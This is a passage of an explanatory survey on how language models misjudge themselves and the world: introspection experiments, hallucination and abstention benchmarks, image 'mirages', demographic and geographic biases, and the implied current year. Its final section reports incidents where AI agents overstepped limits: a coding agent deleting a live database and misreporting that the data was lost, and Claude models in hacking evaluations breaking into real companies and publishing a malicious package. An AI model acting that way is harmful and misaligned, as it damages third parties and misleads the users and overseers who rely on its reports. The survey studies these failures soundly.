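The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses still tended to be concrete, pleasant words. One of the Claude models Lindsey tested often reported injections when there were none, and it also favoured "apple" in those cases.

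Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. An injected concept also makes a model more likely to talk about that concept, and this could explain the correct guesses. Three further experiments support them:

- They replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the name of the injected concept. In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.
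- When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, correct identification fell sharply.
- Correct guesses came later in the replies than wrong ones, as one would expect if the injection needed time to influence the words.

They compare this with a 1977 theory of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In their reading, people do notice something unusual happening in their minds, but then make up what it is.

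A general tendency to agree may also explain some of the apparent detection. At many layers, an injection made Qwen about as likely to report that another model had received a thought as to report one of its own. Even at settings where the two rates differed, Qwen agreed in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still found more yes answers to the main question than to any of these, so the tendency to agree can't explain all of the detection at those settings.

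A model's middle layers may also contain information that is missing from its answer. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which the model denied that anything had been injected, and converted the activity of its middle layers into word probabilities. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often between 10 and 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers reduced it again.

### What counts as introspection

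*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but raises a different objection, that this detection may not be introspection. A model might represent the fact that it is in an unusual state, which would be introspection in Lindsey's sense. Or it might be sensitive to irregularities in general and report this one because somebody asked. Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for the first explanation.

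*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows up on injection experiments by the lead author of the Haiku study, who also worked on this paper. Detection rates were moderate, with no false alarms, across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model took the role of the assistant it had been trained to play. The paper also discusses the concern, which other researchers call causal bypassing, that an injection might produce a correct report without passing through the state the model is supposed to be reporting.

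Researchers can train models to detect injections much more reliably. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports 85% accuracy and no false alarms after fine-tuning, with injections at a single token. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites another model, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B, that detected 95.5% of injections, but argues that such training may install a mechanism for this one task. If so, a high score would be weak evidence of what models could do before the training. *Training Introspective Behavior* did not test whether its model also got better at recognising words that somebody else had inserted into its responses. A higher detection rate also doesn't imply that a model would describe its own arithmetic more accurately.

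## Tests of factual accuracy and of knowing when not to answer

Tracing a confabulation inside a model can show how it arose, but not how often models confabulate. To measure that, researchers give models large sets of questions with known answers. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model would give as many correct answers and as few incorrect ones as possible. These goals conflict when a model is unsure, because declining to answer avoids a possible error but also gives up a possible correct answer.

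### Accuracy, errors and abstentions

In a post about their paper on confabulation, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The last two rows of this table follow from the first three:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right | 33% | 99% |

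A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Kalai and colleagues criticise the incentive to guess that such rankings create. The figures are OpenAI's own, and the two models probably differ in more than their willingness to decline. Still, no single rate is enough to judge a model, because a model can avoid all errors by declining every question, or get the highest accuracy its knowledge allows by always guessing.

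*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) combines the rates into one score. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrites or removes any that are ambiguous. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020.

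The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another language model grades the answers. Asked for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, a model is right if it answers 24.8, partially right if it answers 25, and wrong if it answers 28.0. If c answers are right, p partially right and i wrong, and the model abstains a times, then

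index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, rather than among all its answers. A model that got 99 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last one would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

The index deducts one point for each wrong answer, the penalty Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 50%. A hospital would presumably want a much higher threshold. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always abstained would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they first tested. They selected questions that were difficult for leading models, so the error rates don't indicate how often the models err in ordinary use.

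### Scores in autumn 2026

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had slightly higher accuracy (39%, compared with 36%) but scored lower because of their hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to better accuracy, 14 points above Grok 4's. Its accuracy of about 53% and score of 13 imply that it still answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44.

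Newer models differ widely in how they reach a high score. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives the accuracy and hallucination rates of Argon and Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives enough figures to work out the same breakdown for two other models on a revised version of the test:

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
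| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 51% | 7% | 42% | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

(Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives Astra a hallucination rate of 54% instead of 51%, which would make 20% of its answers wrong.)

Astra and Argon have the same index because Argon gave about 12 percentage points fewer right answers but also about 12 fewer wrong ones, and the index deducts one point per error. Carbon gave 9 points fewer right answers than Fable but 17 points fewer wrong ones, so its index is higher. If each error lost nine points, as it would with a confidence threshold of 90%, Carbon would score roughly 18 and Fable roughly −130. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable, because nobody told the models about such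 a penalty, and they might have declined more often if told.

Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers have trained their models on the public questions.

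Like high accuracy, a low hallucination rate is not a sufficient guide on its own. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. It has only about a billion parameters and almost certainly declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know. Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but its index isn't among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

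Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to penalise errors, and this has happened to a small extent. Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' general ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong answers (Raschka, *AA Intelligence Index*).

Developers' own figures are harder to compare. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro led its FACTS tests with 68.8%. These tests cover answers from memory, search, a supplied document and images, and the models generally did worst on images. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google also reports fewer hallucinations for Argon. But he complains that Google's safety report often leaves the meaning of a score unclear, and that it switches between older models for comparison so that Argon always wins.

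### Confidence and the decision to decline

If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer when it doesn't know, since a perfectly calibrated model could answer every question and attach 10% confidence to its guesses.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. On open questions, models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true, and these estimates were also fairly good. Models trained to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one could partly do so on new kinds of questions, but their predictions were less well calibrated there. Base models therefore have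 usable information about their own knowledge, though OpenAI's results for GPT-4 suggest that later training can make calibration worse.

More recent models seem to recognise some gaps in their knowledge much better than others. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. Some were about invented artworks and research papers, and others, worded the same way, were about real but little-known ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and struggled more with the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to encourage a guess, while an invented one leaves none. This explanation fits the familiarity features found in Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

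Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering helps a model decline. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did. Yet o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined only 1% of the time. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, reasoning made GPT-5.2 decline much more often but tended to make the DeepSeek models decline less often. Fan and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions on which reasoning made models decline less often, and a 2025 warning by Song and colleagues that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can have the same effect. How often a model declines probably depends more on what developers reward during training than on whether it reasons.

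Training a model to abstain can make it withhold right answers as well as wrong ones. Measuring properly how many right answers are lost would require training the same model with and without a reward for abstaining. Comparisons between products give only a rough idea. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half the questions and still got almost as many right as o4-mini, so if the two have similar factual knowledge, most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. Argon seems to have withheld more right answers, because it got 12 percentage points fewer questions right than Astra, although some of that gap may be a difference in knowledge.

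### Answers that cite sources

Web search makes short factual questions much easier. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, which is close to the highest meaningful score because about 3% of the test is probably faulty. They built HalluHard to be more like real conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. The model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims. After each of its first two answers, a second language model asks a follow-up question.

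An automated judge then breaks the answers into single claims, looks up the cited sources and reads their full text where it can. A claim has a reference failure if the source doesn't exist or the model gets its details wrong, and a content failure if the source doesn't support the claim. In one content failure, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the test's questions must have answers that stay the same over time. For coding, the judge instead looks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and counts the whole response as an error if it finds even one.

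Web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. But it slightly raised Opus's error rate in coding (from 25.7% to 29.0%) and GPT-5.2's in law (from 33.5% to 35.6%). The averages combine error rates per claim in three fields with error rates per response in coding, so they aren't the share of answers that were wrong.

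The difference between the two types of failure is clearest in the research questions. With search, Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Many claims fail in both ways, because an invented paper can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from all failed claims leaves those that cite a real source for something it doesn't say:

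| Model | Source invented or misidentified | Real source doesn't support the claim | All failed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search therefore removed most of the invented references in both models. It halved the rate at which Opus misreported real sources but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues think this difference comes from the models' choice of sources. Opus cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link. Misreported sources are harder for users to catch than invented ones, since looking up the reference confirms that it exists.

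The rates measure whether sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true, so a true statement with the wrong citation counts as an error. The judge also makes mistakes. On more than 120 claims from ten responses, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time about references but only 87.9% about content.

### Size, reasoning and longer conversations

Larger models made fewer errors on HalluHard. Without search or reasoning, the average error rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. The rate also fell with size among the Claude 4.5 models, from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. The newer GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5, with an error rate of 58.8% without reasoning.

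Turning on reasoning reduced GPT-5's error rate by 7 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 5, but made no meaningful difference to DeepSeek's model. Increasing the amount of reasoning didn't reliably reduce errors further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Opus's error rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more claims and references, which creates more opportunities for error.

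*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on small, completely specified worlds, so the errors don't come from missing knowledge about the real world. On its hardest grid-world tests, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate only from 19.5% to 17.8%. OpenAI's much older o3 had the lowest rate, 15.5%. The researchers selected these tests because several models did badly on them, so the rates apply only to difficult cases.

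Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next. On HalluHard's questions about law, research and medicine, the error rate rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later. On coding questions, the error rate fell as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues explain that coding conversations usually start with a broad request and then narrow to a particular function or bug, which leaves less room for invention.

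### Images that were never there

Models sometimes answer questions as if they had information that they were never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about images but left out the images. The questions covered 20 categories, including medical scans, street scenes and printed text. All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

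The researchers, most of them at Stanford, use the word "mirages" for a model's descriptions of images it was never given. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a skin photograph, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. It sometimes reported normal results or made no diagnosis, but overall it more often diagnosed a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model might return a cancer diagnosis without mentioning that the photograph was missing.

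Models can also get many image questions right without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models six standard benchmarks without the pictures, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because guessing at random on a multiple-choice test also earns points. The results for GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks show how much difference this makes:

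| Benchmark | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Share kept | Share kept after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |

About half of the model's advantage over chance remains without the images. Some of this is legitimate, since a medical question may describe symptoms in enough detail to suggest the diagnosis. But a model that relied on the image should have pointed out that it was missing.

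The study's most extreme result concerns ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions and answers without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. It must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answers, so ranking first on this test is not evidence that a model can read X-rays.

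Test designers often look for such patterns by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess, but this check may miss many of them. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in the table when asked to guess than when given the question without the image or any mention that it was missing. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden regularities in the questions only when it proceeds as if there were an image. They didn't examine its internal activity, and the request to guess might also have made it reason less carefully.

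Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models being compared gets right without its image. This leaves only about a quarter of the questions in the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA drops from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter tends to keep questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so a model that relies on the wording will do worse than chance on them. They therefore use the filtered scores only to compare models with one another, and the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. They also recommend that testers routinely run image benchmarks with the images removed and report how much the score changes.

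## Comparisons of a model's picture of people, places and time with data

Factual tests count wrong answers, but the count doesn't show whether the errors are mostly in one direction. Suppose a model estimates the populations of a hundred cities and is too high about as often as too low. Its errors mostly cancel out in an average, and asking again may produce a different answer, which warns the user. If the model underestimates all the poorer cities, the average is wrong too, and the same error recurs each time the user asks. Other models may share the error because they learned from similar text, and the user may share it too. Researchers can detect such errors only by comparing many answers with outside data.

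An error in a model's answers has at least three possible causes. The training text may describe some people, places or periods more fully than others. Developers may have later trained the model to give agreeable or cautious answers. Or the prompt may have caused the error, in which case a different prompt could remove it. Researchers can easily check for this by changing the prompt, but few can change a model's training.

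### People's choices

Would you rather have $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10? Both options have an expected value of $5, meaning the average payoff over many repetitions. Where the expected values differ, a simple theory of rational choice says to take the higher one, but people often don't. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested whether models anticipate this. They used 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people, and had models predict the choices either directly or after reasoning in writing. The predictions had these correlations with people's choices and with the expected-value rule:

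| Model | People, direct | People, after reasoning | Rule, direct | Rule, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlate with the rule at only 0.48. Reasoning brought the predictions slightly closer to people's choices and much closer to the rule, but it increased the average squared error in three of the four models. The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 is somewhat exaggerated because the human data are proportions, which can't perfectly match an all-or-nothing rule, while each model gave one fixed answer per problem after reasoning. But the models' predictions still leaned towards the rule when Liu and colleagues asked for proportions.

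The models leaned towards rationality mainly when they reasoned first, so the form of the question matters. Adding a demographic profile of the person made little difference. When GPT-4o predicted monkeys' choices, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people actually chose. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the training text contributes, because editing removes mistakes and fallacies from it, and that later training does too, because raters may reward the behaviour they expect from a model. They tested neither explanation.

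Their second experiment suggests why users might overlook the error. People and models saw 47 choices between sets of candies and judged how strongly each choice showed a preference for one candy. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and both closely matched a theory that assumes people choose rationally. People expect others to be more rational than they are, so a forecast with the same flaw will look reasonable to them.

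Much of the newer evidence concerns models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless the prompt tells them otherwise, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also found that leading reasoning models come close to the rational benchmark. Models don't always favour self-interest, though. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), they split money more fairly than people do and cooperate more often, and these differences have persisted across new generations of models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but often rational ones on tasks about beliefs.

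A model's own choices are poor evidence of what it predicts people will do. In one task in *S1CogBench* (2026), the best open model, Nox, gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 21%, which is worse than the 25% from guessing evenly. In another task, Nox led the open models on both measures.

Models can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium products. For instance, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the purchase was described as a treat as when it was described as routine. People react the same way, and the theory that Sun and colleagues tested attributes this to a shift of attention from price to quality. In the ten models where they could measure this shift, only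 26% of the combinations of model and description showed it for both price and quality.

Models do better at forecasting how a large sample will respond to a survey experiment. In *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, a study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, GPT-4 simulated the participants of 70 experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, even for studies published after its training cutoff. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured effects. However, the predicted effects were systematically too large. A high correlation doesn't rule out this error, because a forecast that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1.

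### Speaking for a group

Good averages can also hide errors about particular groups. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models from 2023 to speak as members of 16 groups of Americans, defined by race, gender, age or disability. For comparison, they recruited 3,200 people, some of whom answered as members of their own group while others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

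Wang and colleagues used six measures of similarity to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of a group's members or those of people imitating them. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per group for each question. On what life is like in America, the answers were significantly closer to the imitators' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the counts for the same groups were 15, 27 and 32 out of 48. These counts show how consistent the effect was, not its size. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect did not appear on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

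The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three points on a five-point scale. Making GPT-4's output more random turned the text into nonsense before the answers became as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute the outsider's view to training text. Writers seldom state their own identity, so a passage that mentions "a Black man" may well have been written by someone who isn't one. When they replaced such labels with names like Darnell Pierre, the answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of people in these groups. This fits the explanation, but it also shows that the answers depend on how the prompt is worded.

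Their explanation for the lack of variety, that predicting text rewards the most likely answer, is less convincing. A model gets the best training score when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, which preserves minority answers. Later training is a more plausible cause. One of the four models had learned from conversations without moralising answers, and its answers still varied less than people's, so caution can't explain everything. But its developers had fine-tuned it to converse, so later training could still have reduced the variety.

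Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, provide better evidence about later training. They had 45 models predict how people's answers divide among the options of multiple-choice questions from 20 data sets. If P is the real distribution, Q the prediction and U an even split, the score is essentially

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where TVD (total variation distance) is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a model predicts a 90–10 split. If people do split 90–10, it scores 100. If they split 60–40, the prediction is off by 30 points and an even split by only 10, so the score is −200. The benchmark averages the denominator over each data set, which softens such extremes.

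The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them where people are divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposite effects of tuning, which helps models follow the task but concentrates their predictions too much on one answer. They read base models' predictions from the models' probabilities but asked tuned models to write percentages, so a simple comparison of the two groups' scores would also reflect this difference in method.

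More information about each person helps less than one might expect. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving a model one person's answers to over 500 questions, then compared twins and people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale:

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
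|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers reach. The twins also varied too little, and Peng and colleagues list stereotyping and excessive rationality among the twins' distortions. A revised version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that combining surveys with interviews reduced most of these distortions, but reduced excessive rationality in only one game, the prisoner's dilemma.

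Some 2026 studies find that extra detail can even reduce variety. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that the more elaborate the invented personas were, the more alike they behaved. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) attributes the problem to treating identity as a fixed attribute, since real people behave differently in different contexts. If so, the lack of variety is partly due to how the question is posed. Cautious training also affected at least one model, described in *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which sometimes refused to play a person with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against stereotypes.

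Training can also improve a model's picture of people. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better than the original model's.

### Ratings of places

Probes of Llama-2's internal map tested whether the model represents where places are. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) studied how models judge what places are like. They gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of locations around the world and asked them to rate each one from 0.0 to 9.9.

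On topics with known answers, the models' ratings were fairly accurate. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with actual infant mortality and 0.76 with actual population density. But the errors followed a pattern, with the models underranking population density in Africa and India and infant mortality in parts of South and Southeast Asia.

Manvi and colleagues also asked the models to rate residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. They had no facts to compare these ratings with, and counted any systematic geographic pattern as bias. The models gave low ratings to people in much of Africa and parts of the Middle East and South Asia. Intelligence ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Mixtral correlated at 0.62 to 0.67 with infant survival, a proxy for living conditions. The models agreed little on control topics that should hardly vary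 by place, such as body temperature, so the pattern isn't simply a side effect of asking for ratings.

Their bias score combines three quantities:

B = ρ × MAD × a².

Here ρ is the rank correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answers. Refusing half the questions therefore cuts the score to a quarter. Average scores ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 to 0.54 for Gemini Pro.

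A low score may reflect cautious answers more than a lack of bias. GPT-4 Turbo's written ratings of morality had a correlation of only 0.10 with infant survival. When Manvi and colleagues instead averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, the correlation rose to 0.55. Some of the rating differences this revealed are tiny, though, and a rank correlation ignores their size.

The study can't separate the effect of training text from that of later training, because Manvi and colleagues assumed that the bias came from the text and varied neither. It does show that the question affects the ratings. The models could give population figures for the regions whose density they underrated, so some of the error arises when they turn knowledge into a rating. The prompt also allowed only a number as an answer. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similarly restrictive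 format, with 100 prompts that force a choice between regions.

### What year it is

People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so text collected for training contains relatively little about the most recent months. OLMo 2, an open model, has a cutoff of December 2023, but in the main part of its training text, the most common year in phrases of the form "In [year]" was 2008. A model that learns the current date from such text may place the present too early.

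van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this with verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after a future year, "will". They took the first year for which present and future verbs were more probable than past ones as the model's implied present. Of 13 base models, eight were one or two calendar years behind their cutoff, four matched it and one was a year ahead.

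For OLMo 2, the researchers could compare the year the models treated as the present with the training text. Simple counts of years and verb tenses in the text suggested a present year of 2017 or 2020 for the first stage of training, depending on the method, and 2023 or 2024 for the second. The year the two OLMo 2 models treated as the present moved from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

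Asking directly for the current year gave a different result. The base models' answers averaged between 2011 and 2016 and varied with the wording, but after instruction tuning the models consistently answered 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues then changed the tuning data. When the data contained no years, the smaller model answered 2021. When they moved every year forward by 200, it answered 2223, although its verb tenses still implied 2022. In these models, then, the ordinary training text mainly determined the year implied by verb tenses, while later training mainly determined the year given in direct answers.

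Putting a date in the prompt works for the stated year but much less well for verb tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 351 different years, from 1900 to 2250:

| Model | States the year in the prompt | Verb tense matches that year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, tuned on prompts with a date | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

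The low figures exaggerate the problem for a model that is a year or two out of date, because most of these years are far from the real present and the test requires an exact match. When the prompt gave 2029, for example, OLMo 2's tenses shifted to 2029. But a model can repeat today's date correctly and still treat it as the future, which may be one reason an agent took a 2026 date as proof that it was in a simulation.

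## Case reports of agents that misjudged where they were

An agent with a false belief about its situation may take hundreds of actions before anyone notices, whereas a user can correct a chatbot that gets the year wrong. Situational beliefs include a model's beliefs about who it is, what it can undo, and whether it is in a test or in real use. The last of these can determine whether an action does harm, because the commands used to break into a computer in a simulated hacking exercise may be the same ones used to commit a crime outside it.

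Two cases from 2025 involved simpler mistakes. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The model told customers to pay into an account that it had invented, and later offered to deliver goods in person, as if it had a body. In the other case, a coding agent from Replit deleted a user's live database and told him that he couldn't recover the data, although he could. These false statements were confabulations, like o3's claims to have run code, but a customer might have tried to pay into the invented account, and the user might have given up on his data. People were there to notice these mistakes, whereas in the more serious cases of 2026, agents worked alone for many hours.

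### Real systems taken for simulated ones

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the model did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look.

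Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into an outside system. It later found a seventh case in transcripts the search had missed. These counts don't show how often models misjudge where they are, because a model that never came across a real system had no chance to make this mistake.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, was responsible for four of the six runs. It failed to reach its goal in the fictional company's systems and then found a real company with almost the same name. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

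Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, reasoned correctly at first. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and noted that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates and the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine. Models often assume the date is earlier than it is. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 got into a security company's infrastructure. When automated scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the simulation.

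The third was an internal research model. It lost contact with its assigned target, searched elsewhere and broke into a real company's system. Late in the run it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

### Was the belief reasonable?

In July, Anthropic thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not reliably act as its developers intend. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that a model has left the exercise.

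Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that it is in a simulation. If it then sees evidence that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, its confidence should fall to about 91%, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength should lower it to about 50%. But evidence that a simulation would imitate anyway, such as a realistic company website, is equally likely in both cases and shouldn't change the estimate. A whole working internet, with email providers, payment pages and security companies that react to new software, is much harder to explain as a simulation.

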